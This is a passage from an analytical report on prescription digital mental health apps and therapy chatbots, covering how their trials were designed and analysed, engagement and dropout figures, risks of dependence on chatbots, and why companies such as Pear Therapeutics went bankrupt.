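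Replacing therapy hours made the test harder for reSET and brought the trial closer to a comparison with a rival treatment than its usual-care label suggests. But the prizes made the test easier, because rewarding patients for staying off drugs, known as contingency management, is itself a treatment. *Digital mental health tools for use by individuals in opioid use recovery*, a 2026 review, describes a 124-person trial of DynamiCare, an app built around such rewards. People who used the app attended about 20% more of their programme and were more likely to hand in urine samples later in the trial. Since reSET's endpoints were also abstinence and staying in treatment, the prizes could plausibly explain part of its advantage.

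The researchers apparently saw the lessons and the prizes as a single treatment. They tested a desktop program called the Therapeutic Education System, and *Acceptability and effectiveness of a web-based psychosocial intervention*, which analyses data from the same trial, lists the prize scheme as a component of the program. The FDA dealt with the problem through the label, which restricts reSET to patients who also have a contingency management system, and through instructions for clinics on how to run one. This is reasonable in principle, but it leaves the size of the software's own contribution unknown.

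Another concern was the setting. Most patients used the desktop program at clinics, where staff might notice that somebody was intoxicated or struggling. The FDA's summary on Innolitics describes an extra analysis of patients who used the program off-site, who also did significantly better than patients receiving usual care (p = 0.0029). The agency considered off-site use more representative of how patients would use the app. But patients were not randomly assigned to use the program off-site, and those who did may have had steadier lives. In fact, abstinence was higher off-site in both groups.

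Pear relied on the same desktop program for its evidence on reSET-O, and on a browser program for Somryst. The change of screen seems a minor weakness compared with the prizes if the lessons stay the same. Rejoyn largely avoids this weakness because participants in the Mirai trial used a smartphone app.

The reSET result also depends on which patients are analysed. Among the 108 patients whose main drug was an opioid, only 5.7% of the reSET group were abstinent at the end, compared with 15.9% in usual care (p = 0.0415). The FDA excluded such patients from the authorised use, which was clearly right for their safety. Without them, the abstinence rates were 40.3% with reSET and 17.6% in usual care, a much wider gap than in the full trial. Excluding the subgroup with the worst result tends to widen the gap even if that result was due to chance, so the figures for all 507 patients are a safer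 guide to the overall effect.

Even those figures vary with the method of analysis. The FDA's summary reports that, for all patients, the odds of abstinence were 2.22 times as high with reSET. *Online Intervention as Strategy to Reach Men*, which summarises the researchers' journal article on the same trial, reports 1.62 times. Both results favour reSET and are statistically significant, but a clinic deciding whether the app is worth the money might reasonably reach a different conclusion from each.

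### Endpoints and labels

The reSET-O trial solved the prize problem by offering rewards to both groups. All 170 patients had opioid dependence and took buprenorphine, a medication that reduces craving and withdrawal. They all had urine tests three times a week and saw a clinician every other week, but only one group also had the computer lessons. This makes a difference between the groups much easier to attribute to the lessons.

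The researchers had chosen abstinence as the primary outcome, measured by each patient's longest documented run without opioids or cocaine. According to the summary on Innolitics, reSET-O's ability to improve abstinence "has not been established as clinically significant". Fewer patients dropped out with the lessons, and Pear based its claim on that. It argued that keeping patients in the programme is a key goal of any outpatient addiction treatment, which is true, particularly when the programme supplies their medication. Still, a p-value of 0.0224 is weaker evidence when the outcome was not the primary one. *How effective are remote and/or digital interventions*, a meta-analysis from 2025, also recorded "some concerns" about bias in the trial's figures on days of drug use.

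In response, the FDA authorised only the narrower claim. According to the *reSET-O* entry in AccessGUDID, the federal database of medical devices, the app has not been shown to reduce illicit drug use or improve abstinence.

The EndeavorRx trial had a similar gap between its endpoint and what families want. It enrolled children aged 8 to 12 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), who played either EndeavorRx or a word game for about 25 minutes a day, five days a week. The word game was a good control because it was also challenging and took the same amount of time. The primary endpoint was a score on a computer test in which the child presses a button when a target appears and holds back when it doesn't.

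EndeavorRx players improved more on this test, with an effect size of about 0.3. But parents' and clinicians' ratings of the children's symptoms improved in both groups, with no significant difference between the groups. Without a control group, Akili could have reported that parents saw their children's ADHD improve.

An attention test is useful as an endpoint because a computer scores it, so a hopeful parent can't influence the result. But the game and the test both reward quick, accurate responses to things on a screen, and children may get better at that without finding it any easier to finish their homework. The FDA again handled this problem through the label, which limits the claim to attention. Lakhan found that, of the thirteen products he examined, only EndeavorRx and reSET-O had authorised uses that didn't mention treating a disease.

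### Rejoyn's missed endpoint

Rejoyn's label says that it treats symptoms of major depressive disorder, but the app missed its primary endpoint. In the prespecified analysis of 354 people, the p-value was 0.0568, above the threshold of 0.049. *Digital Mental Health*, a 2026 review of authorised psychiatric products, also reports the result as not statistically significant.

The intention-to-treat analysis of all 386 people, which gave a p-value of 0.0211, was also planned in advance, but as a supporting analysis. Carpenter attributes the different results to the full group being about 10% larger, "which provided more power to detect a treatment effect".

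The published figures don't really support this explanation. More participants should make an estimate more precise, but the standard error, which measures imprecision, was 0.93 points in the smaller group and 0.92 in the full one. The p-value fell mainly because the estimated difference rose from 1.78 points to 2.12. If the difference had stayed at 1.78, the p-value in the full group would have been about 0.053, and Rejoyn would still have missed the threshold. At least 19 of the 32 additional people had used one of the apps but lacked the scores needed for the main analysis, so the statisticians had to estimate their results from other participants' data. The full analysis is still legitimate, and many researchers prefer it because it preserves the randomised groups.

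The two analyses agree closely. The 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0 to 3.6 points in the main analysis and from 0.3 to 3.9 in the full one. Rejoyn probably helps a little more than the sham, and the benefit could be anything from negligible to modest. The FDA was allowed to clear the app on this evidence because the rule for psychiatric apps sets no minimum effect. In its summary, Otsuka argues that the trial demonstrated safety and effectiveness, citing the other depression scales as support.

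Some of Otsuka's public claims leave out the comparison. Carpenter told Psychiatrist.com that, on average, participants reported a reduction "from moderately severe to mild" with Rejoyn. This is accurate, but Hudgens and colleagues report that sham users went from moderately severe to moderate on the same questionnaire. Sham users' scores fell by 5.15 points and Rejoyn users' by 6.93, so the sham group improved about three quarters as much.

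Carpenter also says Rejoyn's effect size is comparable to that of standard antidepressants, but acknowledges that no study has compared them directly. The comparison is weak because the trials differed in their patients, their controls and how much room patients had left to improve. Antidepressant trials typically compare a drug with a dummy pill, while everyone in Mirai was already taking an antidepressant that hadn't helped enough.

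### A sham for a chatbot

Rejoyn's designers could replace faces with shapes in the control because they had a theory about which part of the exercise mattered. Knowing what to remove from a therapy chatbot is much harder. The benefit might come from CBT techniques, such as testing a frightening prediction against the evidence, or from the conversation itself, in which users put a worry into words and get an attentive reply. If the conversation is the active ingredient, a control that can hold a good conversation contains the treatment, but participants can easily recognise a control that can't.

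No single control solves this, but each would isolate something different. The table assumes a generative chatbot that delivers CBT for depression.

| Control | What a difference between the groups would isolate |
|---|---|
| Waitlist | Everything about having the chatbot, including expectation |
| Sham app without conversation, such as a memory task | Conversation and CBT together |
| The same CBT material as fixed lessons | Getting the material through conversation |
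| Rule-based chatbot with the same CBT material | Replies composed for the individual user |
| Generative chatbot that discusses only neutral topics | Talking about one's problems, together with CBT |
| Generative chatbot that listens and sympathises but uses no CBT | CBT techniques |
| General assistant, such as ChatGPT | What the specialist design adds to a product people already have |
| Human therapist using CBT | Whether the software does better or worse than a person |

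The neutral chatbot is the nearest equivalent to Rejoyn's shapes. It could run on the same foundation model as the therapy chatbot, write as fluently and ask about films or cooking for as long. But a depressed man who is asked about cooking may answer that he has stopped eating since his wife left. The chatbot must then either change the subject, which would be unkind and might make him worse, or respond to what he said, and so begin to provide some of the therapy being tested. It would also need to respond to suicidal messages in the same way as the therapy chatbot, because leaving that out of a control would be unethical.

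The sympathetic listener avoids this problem and would probably be the more convincing sham, but a null result would be hard to interpret. If both groups improved by 7 points, the usual reading would be that the therapy chatbot had failed to beat its control. The same result could also mean that conversation works very well and CBT adds nothing to it, or that both groups would have recovered without any chatbot.

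Researchers could separate these possibilities by varying conversation and CBT independently, in a four-group arrangement called a factorial trial. Here are some invented results, as average falls on the PHQ-9:

| | Without CBT | With CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed content | 3 points | 5 points |
| Generative chatbot | 6 points | 7 points |

In this example, the CBT chatbot beats the sympathetic listener by 1 point, the fixed CBT lessons by 2 and the neutral fixed content by 4. All three differences measure the same chatbot's efficacy, but detecting them requires trials of very different sizes. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the effect sizes are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the rule of thumb gives about 400, 100 and 25 people per group. A company with a limited budget therefore has a reason to choose the comparison with neutral content, even though that comparison would be the least informative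 about why the chatbot works.

A factorial trial needs about four times as many participants to detect a difference between two effects as to detect a simple effect of the same size. Here that difference is 1 point, because conversation adds 3 points without CBT but only 2 with it. The listener might also deliver some CBT. Language models have learned from a great deal of self-help writing, so one instructed only to sympathise may still suggest that a user question her gloomy thoughts. Researchers would have to read or score conversations from both groups to find out how much CBT the listener had delivered, whereas they could be sure that Rejoyn's sham delivered none.

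Control participants, whether on a waitlist or using the neutral app, can also open a general assistant on their phones and talk with it about their depression. If many did so, a trial designed to compare a chatbot with no chatbot would in practice compare two chatbots. Researchers should therefore ask all participants about their use of other chatbots, and a group assigned to a general assistant may be a more realistic comparison than a waitlist.

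The best comparison depends on what the maker wants to claim. Comparing the chatbot with a credible app without conversation could be enough to claim that it treats depression, because the patient receives the conversation and the CBT together. To claim that CBT is the reason patients improve, which the FDA's requirement to validate "the model of behavioral therapy" seems to call for, the maker would also need to compare the chatbot with the sympathetic listener. A health insurer might care about neither comparison if its members could get the same benefit from an assistant they already use.

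## Engagement, adherence and dropout

Papers often use "dropout" both for people who stop using an app and for trial participants whose symptoms the researchers are unable to measure, which makes dropout figures hard to compare between papers.

Suppose a doctor prescribes an app with four lessons a week for twelve weeks. A patient's engagement is how much, how long and in what way she uses the app. Her adherence is how closely that use matches the prescribed dose. If she stops opening the app in week five, she has dropped out of the treatment. If she stops answering the researchers' questionnaires, she has dropped out of the study. She can do either without the other. "Attrition" can mean either kind of dropout, so readers have to check which one a paper reports.

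*Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026), a review of 23 studies, reports three measures separately. In the median study, 18.4% of participants were lost to follow-up, 18.7% did not complete the treatment, and participants completed about 71% of their sessions. The first two figures are close partly by chance, since not every study reported both. Loss to follow-up ranged from 5.3% to 87%.

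"Completing" a programme can mean doing rather little of it. *Feasibility of a Digital Coaching Program for Improving Mental Well-Being* (2025) reports that 77% of 588 people completed an eight-week coached programme, but it counts anyone who took part in at least four weeks as a completer. Average use fell from 49 minutes in the first week to 8 in the last.

### Dropout in trials and in ordinary use

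*Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (Kraiss, Fiß et al., 2026) is the largest recent analysis of app trials. Across 169 trials with 41,807 participants, 28.0% of people in the app groups and 23.7% in the comparison groups had dropped out by the end of treatment, which typically lasted about six weeks. People on a waitlist have a reason to stay in a trial, since they get the app at the end.

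The best pooled figure for chatbots comes from older trials. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) covered 41 trials published by June 2022, before most generative chatbots existed. About 22% of people in the chatbot groups failed to complete the final assessment, again more than in the control groups. The rate was 18% in trials of up to eight weeks and 27% in longer ones. The two analyses cover different trials and patients, so they don't show that chatbots keep people better than other apps do.

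Outside trials, most people stop using mental health apps within days. The standard figures, now rather old, come from *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019), which examined 93 popular Android apps. A median of 3.9% of new users opened the app on day 15 and 3.3% on day 30. This measure is strict, since someone who used an app only at weekends could count as lost on a Wednesday. Still, the median for breathing apps on day 30 was zero. More recently, *Improving Mental Health and Well-Being Through the Paradym App* (2025) reported that only 787 of 3,237 users came back to repeat the app's questionnaires.

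The 28% dropout in trials and the 3.3% from ordinary use are not directly comparable, because the first mostly reflects who answered the final questionnaire and the second reflects who opened the app. Use is probably still higher in trials, because participants volunteered and many get reminders, payment or calls from staff. Baumel (2025), in *More than a chatbot*, describes this as a trial bias that raises use above what the same product would get in ordinary life.

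### Patients with a prescription

Prescription products do better than the popular apps, but patients still fall well short of the recommended dose. *Evaluation of real‐world outcomes associated with use of a prescription digital therapeutic* (Xiong, Braun and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from 658 patients who filled a first prescription for reSET, excluding those who never filled theirs. Of the 658, 602 completed at least one lesson.

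| Use of reSET among the 602 patients | Share |
|---|---|
| Completed four or more lessons in week 1, as recommended | 73% |
| Completed four or more lessons in week 12 | 36% |
| Completed any lesson in week 12 | 46% |
| Used the app in any way in week 12 | 55% |
| Used the app in any way during weeks 9–12 | 74% |
| Completed all 31 core lessons by the end | 52% |

A company could truthfully describe the same patients as 74% retained or 36% adherent. Most of the researchers worked for Pear, and their summary gives the 74% figure. The 36% figure slightly understates adherence, because some of the patients who did no lessons in week 12 had already finished the core course. The rewards and the clinician's dashboard may also have helped keep some patients engaged, and apps that people download on their own usually have neither. For reSET-O, *Digital Mental Health* reports that 49% of 3,144 patients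 completed all modules.

Some patients leave for reasons unrelated to the therapy. *Sentiment and Thematic Analysis of User Reviews for FDA-Cleared Prescription Digital Therapeutics* (Lakhan, 2025) examined 247 app-store reviews of seven products, 62% of which gave one or two stars. Twenty reviews were mainly about access, such as activation codes that didn't work, and 18 were about crashes and other faults. Only nine were mainly about boredom or frustration. People who post reviews are not typical patients, and half of these reviews were of EndeavorRx, the attention game for children. Still, using a chatbot to make the therapy more interesting would not help patients who cannot log in.

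### How dropout can exaggerate a benefit

A hypothetical trial has 100 people in each group. In the app group, 60 finish and improve by an average of 6 points. In the control group, 90 finish and improve by an average of 3 points.

| | App group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 100 | 100 | |
| People who finish | 60 | 90 | |
| Average improvement among finishers | 6 points | 3 points | 3 points |
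| Average improvement if dropouts did not change | 3.6 points | 2.7 points | 0.9 points |

The last row divides each group's total improvement by the number of people assigned to it. That gives 60 × 6 ÷ 100 = 3.6 for the app group and 90 × 3 ÷ 100 = 2.7 for the controls. The difference between the groups falls from 3 to 0.9, a loss of more than two thirds of the apparent benefit.

The 3-point difference is misleading because it compares only the 60 and the 90 who remained, rather than the two similar groups of 100 created by random assignment. People who found the app useless may have left, and the 60 who remained may have been more motivated or less ill from the start. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this selection by comparing all 200 people, whether or not they used the treatment. It estimates the effect of a doctor offering the app to patients, some of whom may give up on it.

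But intention-to-treat analysis does not supply the missing scores. Counting dropouts as unchanged is only one assumption, and not always a cautious one. If all the dropouts in the example improved by 3 points, as the control finishers did, the average improvement would be 4.8 points in the app group and 3.0 in the control group, a difference of 1.8. If the app group's dropouts instead got worse by 2 points while the control group's stayed the same, the averages would be 2.8 and 2.7, leaving almost no benefit.

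Researchers used to fill in missing scores by carrying forward each person's last recorded score. According to *Digital therapeutics for mental health* (2022), drug trials have increasingly replaced this method with statistical models that use all the scores a person provided. Many of these models assume that people who left would have done about as well as similar people who stayed. Researchers can't check that assumption from the data, because they don't have the later scores of the people who left.

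People who drop out of a trial may not fare like those who stay. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* (2025), a trial with 285 participants, significantly more people had left the chatbot group than the control group by the one-month follow-up. Across the trial, those who left had started with an average anxiety score of 11.2 on the GAD-7, compared with 7.3 for those who stayed. *Mobile App–Guided Exposure Therapy for Panic Disorder With and Without Agoraphobia* (2025) had only 37 people per group. By follow-up, 43% of those with the exposure app had dropped out, compared with 22% of those with a meditation app and 14% of those on the waitlist. The dropouts had looked much like everyone else at the start, which is mildly reassuring, but people who start out alike can fare differently once they confront the situations that make them panic.

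Kraiss and colleagues found that 67% of the trials in their analysis reported following intention-to-treat principles, but they rated only 47% as having a low risk of bias from dropout. This suggests that researchers in a fair number of trials included everyone in the analysis but had to guess too many of the scores. It is better to keep measuring people after they stop using the app. The researchers in the example could have telephoned the 40 people who gave up instead of assuming their scores.

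### Use and improvement

Companies and researchers often report that people who used an app more also improved more. This looks like a dose effect, as when a higher dose of a drug lowers blood pressure further. For example, people who used the chatbot Wysa at least twice a week improved by more than 5 points on the PHQ-9 depression scale, which *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (2025) describes as a dose–response relationship.

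Engagement with apps for depression and anxiety is, on average, only weakly related to improvement. *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2025) pooled 13 trials and found a correlation of 0.16, which, when squared, means that differences in use account for less than 3% of the variation in improvement. Seven more trials had reported no significant relationship without giving figures, and when the researchers counted these as zero, the correlation fell to 0.11.

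Researchers have also had many chances to find a link between engagement and improvement. Linardon and colleagues identified more than 40 measures of engagement, including minutes of use, number of modules and time until last use. Depression trials had tested 42 associations between use and improvement, and nine were statistically significant. The number of activities completed tracked improvement somewhat better than the number of sessions did.

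Even a strong correlation between app use and improvement would not establish a dose effect. Patients may keep using the app because they feel better. Someone with a steady job and a quiet home may find it easier both to do the lessons and to recover. A real dose effect could also be hidden if patients who recover early stop using the app, since they would combine low use with large improvement.

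The way the researchers handled missing information creates another problem with the reSET data. Of the 258 patients who averaged at least four lessons a week in the first month, 81% were abstinent at the end, compared with 26% of the 65 who averaged less than one. But the evidence of abstinence came mostly from patients' own reports in the app, and Xiong and colleagues counted patients with no reports as still using drugs. Anyone who abandoned the app was therefore likely to count as a treatment failure, even if they had stopped using drugs.

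In the final four weeks, 92% of the heavy users and 32% of the light users were still using the app. If nearly all the abstinent patients were among them, then about 88% of the remaining heavy users were abstinent (81 ÷ 92), as were about 81% of the remaining light users (26 ÷ 32). Most of the original gap in abstinence (81% versus 26%) would then reflect who was still using the app to report. Some of the patients who stopped using it had surely relapsed, so the true gap could be larger than seven points, but we can't tell from the data by how much.

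The same choice changes the overall result. About 373 patients had reports in the final weeks and no sign of drug use, which is 62% of all 602 patients but 86% of the 434 who supplied data. Xiong and colleagues give both figures and rightly treat the lower one as more conservative. But it is conservative only about the overall rate, because counting patients without data as not abstinent exaggerates the link between using the therapeutic and recovery.

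To find out whether more use causes more improvement, researchers have to assign the amount of use at random, as Linardon and colleagues recommend. For example, they could offer some patients two sessions a week and others four, then compare everyone in each group, regardless of how many sessions they completed. If they compared only the patients who completed their assigned number of sessions, those patients may differ between the groups in other ways that affect improvement, such as motivation.

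### A randomised trial of generative AI for engagement

In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) tested whether a generative chatbot gets people to do more CBT. They recruited 540 American adults online who had symptoms of anxiety or depression and were not in therapy. They randomly assigned 322 to Limbic Care, an app built around a generative chatbot, and 218 to a digital workbook that presented the same CBT curriculum as fixed text and images. They later excluded nine people from the workbook group who had been exposed to both.

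The app offered CBT exercises through dialogue, open-ended chat for emotional support, and "guided sessions", in which the chatbot explored a problem and then recommended an exercise. The researchers suggested four uses a week for six weeks. They paid participants for answering weekly surveys but not for using either product, which was a sensible way to distinguish dropping out of the study from giving up on the product.

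| | App | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened over six weeks | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes used over six weeks | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Minutes used in week 1 | 20.6 | 6.8 |
| Minutes used in week 6 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Answered the week 6 survey | 82.9% | 83.0% |
| Average fall in anxiety (GAD-7) | 2.46 points | 3.13 points |
| Average fall in depression (PHQ-9) | 2.67 points | 2.68 points |

People opened the app about 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it. Because people were randomly assigned, the difference between the products probably caused this large gain in engagement. However, symptoms improved no more with the app than with the workbook. Anxiety fell slightly more with the workbook, but the difference was not significant, and the workbook group had started with higher anxiety, which left more room to improve.

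This is better evidence about dose than any of the correlations, and it counts against the idea that more minutes bring more benefit. It isn't decisive, because working through an exercise by dialogue takes longer than reading it on a page. People may have spent some of the extra chat time covering the same material more slowly. The team had planned to compare how much of the therapy people completed, but could not track which workbook pages they had viewed. About 10% of the workbook group also printed the workbook, and the team could not time their reading on paper.

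McFadyen and colleagues found that, in both groups, people who spent longer with their materials improved faster. They take this as a sign that the materials had some effect, though more motivated people might have improved faster anyway. App users who did more guided sessions had larger falls in anxiety, but sending more messages in the open-ended chat did not predict improvement. The researchers describe these analyses as exploratory because participants chose which features to use.

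Limbic makes the app, and its own therapists wrote the workbook. All six researchers list Limbic as an affiliation on an earlier study of the app, Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025), *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*. Limbic benefits if the workbook is dull, and McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had validated it independently. This conflict of interest makes the gain in use less certain than the symptom result, which went against the company's interests. Limbic is less careful in its web summary of the earlier study, *Generative AI-Enabled Therapy Support Tool Improves Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*. The summary lists as a key takeaway that the app has a more positive impact if used more often, which the study could not establish because it was observational.

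### Heavy use of a chatbot

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that clinical AI is "an effective solution for improving engagement with CBT". Their trial supports this in the narrow sense of getting people to open the app. The generative chatbot slowed the usual decline in use, but use still fell by three quarters between the first week and the last, and 9.6 openings are only 40% of the 24 that the researchers had suggested.

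More use may not be better. Low use of a scripted course is an obvious failure, because patients can't learn from lessons they never see. Heavy use is rarely a worry because the lessons run out, but a chatbot can keep replying indefinitely. A man who is afraid of the telephone might use one every evening to rehearse a call, then make the call the next day. A woman with health anxiety might ask it twenty times a day whether a mole is cancer, feel relieved for a few minutes each time, and become less able to tolerate not knowing. Both could appear highly engaged in a usage log, and the woman would probably appear more engaged than the man.

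People may use a chatbot heavily because the conversations help them (benefit), because it has become a routine that makes little difference either way (habit), or because they struggle to cope without it or to cut down despite harm (dependence). More than one of these may apply to the same person. A trial could begin to separate them with measures like the following, although the patterns are predictions that need testing.

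| Measure | Benefit | Habit | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms and daily functioning | Improve | Change little | Stay poor or worsen, despite brief relief |
| Use over several months | Falls as the patient recovers | Steady, often at set times | Rises, or the patient tries to cut down and fails |
| Content of conversations | Exercises, with attempts in daily life | Routine check-ins | Repeated requests for reassurance |
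| Contact with other people and services | Steady or increasing | Steady | Decreasing |
| Planned pause in access | Most gains last | Little distress | Distress and a strong urge to return |

The content of conversations matters because total minutes combine different activities. The contrast between guided sessions and open-ended chat in McFadyen's trial is only weak evidence of this. Baumel, who is hopeful about AI in digital therapeutics, suggests that a lesson may teach a new skill better than a conversation does. In the 2019 data from Baumel and colleagues, the two peer-support apps had the highest median retention on day 30, at 8.9%, and their active users spent a median of 35 minutes a day on them. People seem to return for company, which a chatbot can imitate at any hour, but what brings them back does not necessarily treat them.

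Times of use can help identify a habit, but they are weak evidence on their own. Baumel and colleagues found that people used most kinds of app more towards the evening, but used meditation apps most in the morning and at night. Those patterns look like ordinary routines. The reSET patients used their app least between midnight and 5 a.m. A patient who talks to a chatbot at 3 a.m. might be staying up to use it, or might have been awake already, so researchers would need to ask about sleep.

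The Limbic trial is somewhat reassuring about contact with other services. By week 6, participants in both groups thought they were more likely to see a human therapist than they had at the start, and the groups did not differ significantly. Daily functioning also improved about equally in both groups. But six weeks is short, and people who intend to see a therapist may not book an appointment. Trust in AI wellbeing apps rose only among the chatbot users, which could be a reasonable response to a good product or an early step towards relying on it too much.

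The trial provides much less evidence about dependence, because it reported no measure of it. Average use was about an hour over six weeks, which is hardly alarming, but the standard deviation was 69 minutes, larger than the average, so a minority must have used the app far more than the rest. The team also removed app sessions of 93 minutes or longer, 1.9% of the total, because people had probably left the app open. This is a normal way to clean usage data, and the assumption is often correct. But a very long session could also be a sign of dependence, so researchers concerned with dependence should check whether the user was still typing before they delete the session.

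A planned pause would be the most direct test of dependence on a chatbot. After treatment, researchers could randomly assign half the users to two weeks without access and compare their symptoms, distress and daily functioning with those of the other half. Rejoyn's last four weeks, which omit the memory exercises, are a loose precedent. Patients may also get worse because an effective treatment has stopped, so the results would need careful interpretation. A return of the original symptoms would suggest that the patient still needs treatment, while distress mainly about losing the chatbot would suggest dependence. Patients at risk of suicide should not take part, and everyone else would need a clinician they could call.

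Researchers could also vary the dose by giving one group unlimited access and another, say, 20 minutes a day. If the limited group recovered equally well, the extra conversation would not be adding to the treatment. Such a trial would have to be large, because the difference between the groups would probably be small.

Researchers should also ask participants why they stop. The trial of topic-based chatbots did not collect this information, so its results could not show whether people left because they were bored, upset or feeling better. Stopping a scripted course early usually means missing some of the treatment. But a patient counted as a dropout because she stopped using a chatbot in week four may be one of its successes if she stopped because she had started talking to her sister instead.

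## Payment and the failure of companies

A company can go bankrupt even if its app helps patients and has FDA authorisation. The pivotal trial of Somryst, Pear's insomnia app, had the most convincing results of the six compared above, and the FDA cleared the app in 2020. But few insurers agreed to pay for it, and by 2023 Pear had run out of money.

Clinical benefit and FDA authorisation don't guarantee income. Each insurer decides separately whether to pay for an app, for which patients and how much. It may ask whether the app is worth its price compared with treatments it already covers, a question the FDA does not consider. Even with coverage, the company is viable only if its income eventually exceeds the cost of developing, selling and running the app.

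### Pear's rise and bankruptcy

Pear, founded in 2013, wanted to sell software much as drug companies sell drugs. It raised $268 million from private investors and another $175 million by going public in 2021, according to *Pear Therapeutics' Failure* (Tai, Goh and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford business school case that draws on the company's filings. Rychlewski (2023) reports that Pear was valued at $1.6 billion when it went public. Pear told investors to expect revenue of $125 million in 2023 (MedCity News, 2023).

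Pear's actual revenue was $4.2 million in 2021 and $12.7 million in 2022. In 2022, it spent $48 million on research and $79.6 million, more than six times its revenue, on selling and administration. Its operating loss that year was $123.4 million.

Most of the revenue came from state Medicaid programmes, which insure people on low incomes. MedTech Dive (2022) reports that Massachusetts covered Pear's addiction apps for everyone on Medicaid, while Oklahoma and Michigan only set aside money to buy access.

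Pear cut its staff three times but could not raise enough capital to continue. When it filed for bankruptcy on 7 April 2023, it had about $5.2 million in the bank and owed a lender $30 million, according to a summary of the court declaration on ElevenFlo, a website that follows bankruptcies.

Four companies bought most of Pear's assets at auction that May for a combined $6.05 million, less than 0.4% of Pear's former value. Nox Health, a sleep company, paid $3.9 million for Somryst, BioWorld reported. Fierce Biotech's *Pear pulped* reports that Harvest Bio paid $2.03 million for reSET, reSET-O, several unfinished products and Pear's trademarks, and that Click Therapeutics paid $70,000 for the patents behind Pear's development platform. By subtraction, the fourth buyer, Welt, paid about $50,000.

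### How many prescriptions earned money

In 2022, Pear began to publish the figures needed to track prescriptions from the time they were written to payment. The fulfilment rate is the share of prescriptions that patients started, and the payment rate is the share of those started prescriptions for which Pear received any money. The table uses Pear's first-quarter results (Pear Therapeutics, 2022) and its second- and third-quarter reports.

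| Quarter of 2022 | Prescriptions (at least) | Filled | Filled ones that were paid | Paid, out of every 100 written | Paid prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,200 | 57% | 50% | 28.5 | about 2,600 |
| Second | 11,000 | 56% | 45% | 25.2 | about 2,800 |
| Third | 11,400 | 60% | 49% | 29.4 | about 3,400 |

For the first quarter, the calculation is 9,200 × 0.57 × 0.50 ≈ 2,600. Over the three quarters, about 28 of every 100 prescriptions earned money.

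Even that figure probably overstates how often ordinary prescriptions were paid for. When a state bought access in bulk, Pear converted the revenue into an equivalent number of prescriptions and counted them as filled. If, for example, 1,000 of the 9,200 prescriptions came from such deals and all of them were paid for, only about 20% of the ordinary ones brought in any revenue.

Pear received an average of $1,353 per paid prescription in the first quarter. We can use this average to estimate what it would have earned if more patients had started treatment or more insurers had paid.

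| First quarter of 2022 | Paid prescriptions | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rates | 2,600 | $3.5 million |
| Every prescription filled, half of them paid | 4,600 | $6.2 million |
| Every filled prescription paid | 5,200 | $7.1 million |
| Every prescription filled and paid | 9,200 | $12.4 million |

Pear's costs that quarter were $37.5 million, or $24.2 million without research. So it would have lost money even if every patient had started treatment and every insurer had paid in full. To break even at that price, it needed about 27,700 paid prescriptions a quarter, more than ten times what it had. (The first row is higher than the $2.7 million of product revenue that Pear reported, partly because the company had not yet recorded some of the income as earned.)

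### Akili, Better Therapeutics and Woebot

Akili had even less success with insurers. In 2022, doctors wrote 4,558 prescriptions for EndeavorRx, its attention game for children. Families paid out of pocket for 94% of them and insurers reimbursed 3%, according to AIS Health's *Pear Bankruptcy Filing Highlights Reimbursement Barriers for Digital Therapeutics*.

In June 2023, Akili released a version for adults, EndeavorOTC, which needed no prescription. It was free to download, with purchases inside the app from $24.99 to $129.99 (Tai et al.). Later that year, Akili gave up its prescription business. It no longer depended on doctors to prescribe the game or insurers to pay for it, but the game now competed directly with other phone apps. In 2024, Akili sold itself to Virtual Therapeutics, another maker of therapeutic games, for about $34 million.

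Better Therapeutics laid off its entire staff in March 2024, less than a year after the FDA authorised AspyreRx, its app for type 2 diabetes. Click later bought its assets. AspyreRx had gone through De Novo, which Tai and colleagues had suggested might help a company argue for better payment, but any such advantage came too late for Better Therapeutics.

Woebot Health, by contrast, offered a rule-based chatbot that used techniques from CBT and that anyone could download without a prescription. The app launched in 2017 and closed on 30 June 2025, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). A separate version for postpartum depression received an FDA designation for faster review in 2021 but never reached the market as an authorised treatment.

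Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the chatbot's shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, according to *What happened to Woebot?* (Aguilar, 2025). Both were already problems before the company began working out how to add generative AI. *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (STAT, 2025) reports that Darcy also argued that AI is moving faster than the FDA can regulate it.

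Her account better explains why Woebot did not become an authorised treatment than why the existing app closed. The Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* notes that the FDA had not evaluated the products Woebot had on sale. People had used the app for eight years without authorisation, so regulation hadn't kept it off the market. The company lacked a way to make enough money from the app, and authorisation was one possible way to get insurers to pay.

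Generative AI made that plan harder. Woebot could seek authorisation for its scripted chatbot while users got used to more fluent ones, or it could rebuild the product around a language model and face questions that the FDA had not yet answered. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues) reports a trial of a generative version by Woebot's researchers, but that version was some way from being an authorised product.

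Joe Braidwood closed his therapy chatbot, Yara AI, over a safety concern that better payment would not have resolved. *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that he closed it only a year after launching it because he decided it was too dangerous.

Some companies have survived. Click has won clearance for two apps since 2025, most recently Motivista, and Big Health won clearance for two in 2024 after years of selling to employers and health plans. But clearance does not guarantee sales, and survival may depend on other income. Otsuka, a large drug company, can keep Rejoyn on the market even if the app loses money, but a start-up with one chatbot could not do that for long.

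### Why insurers and patients did not pay

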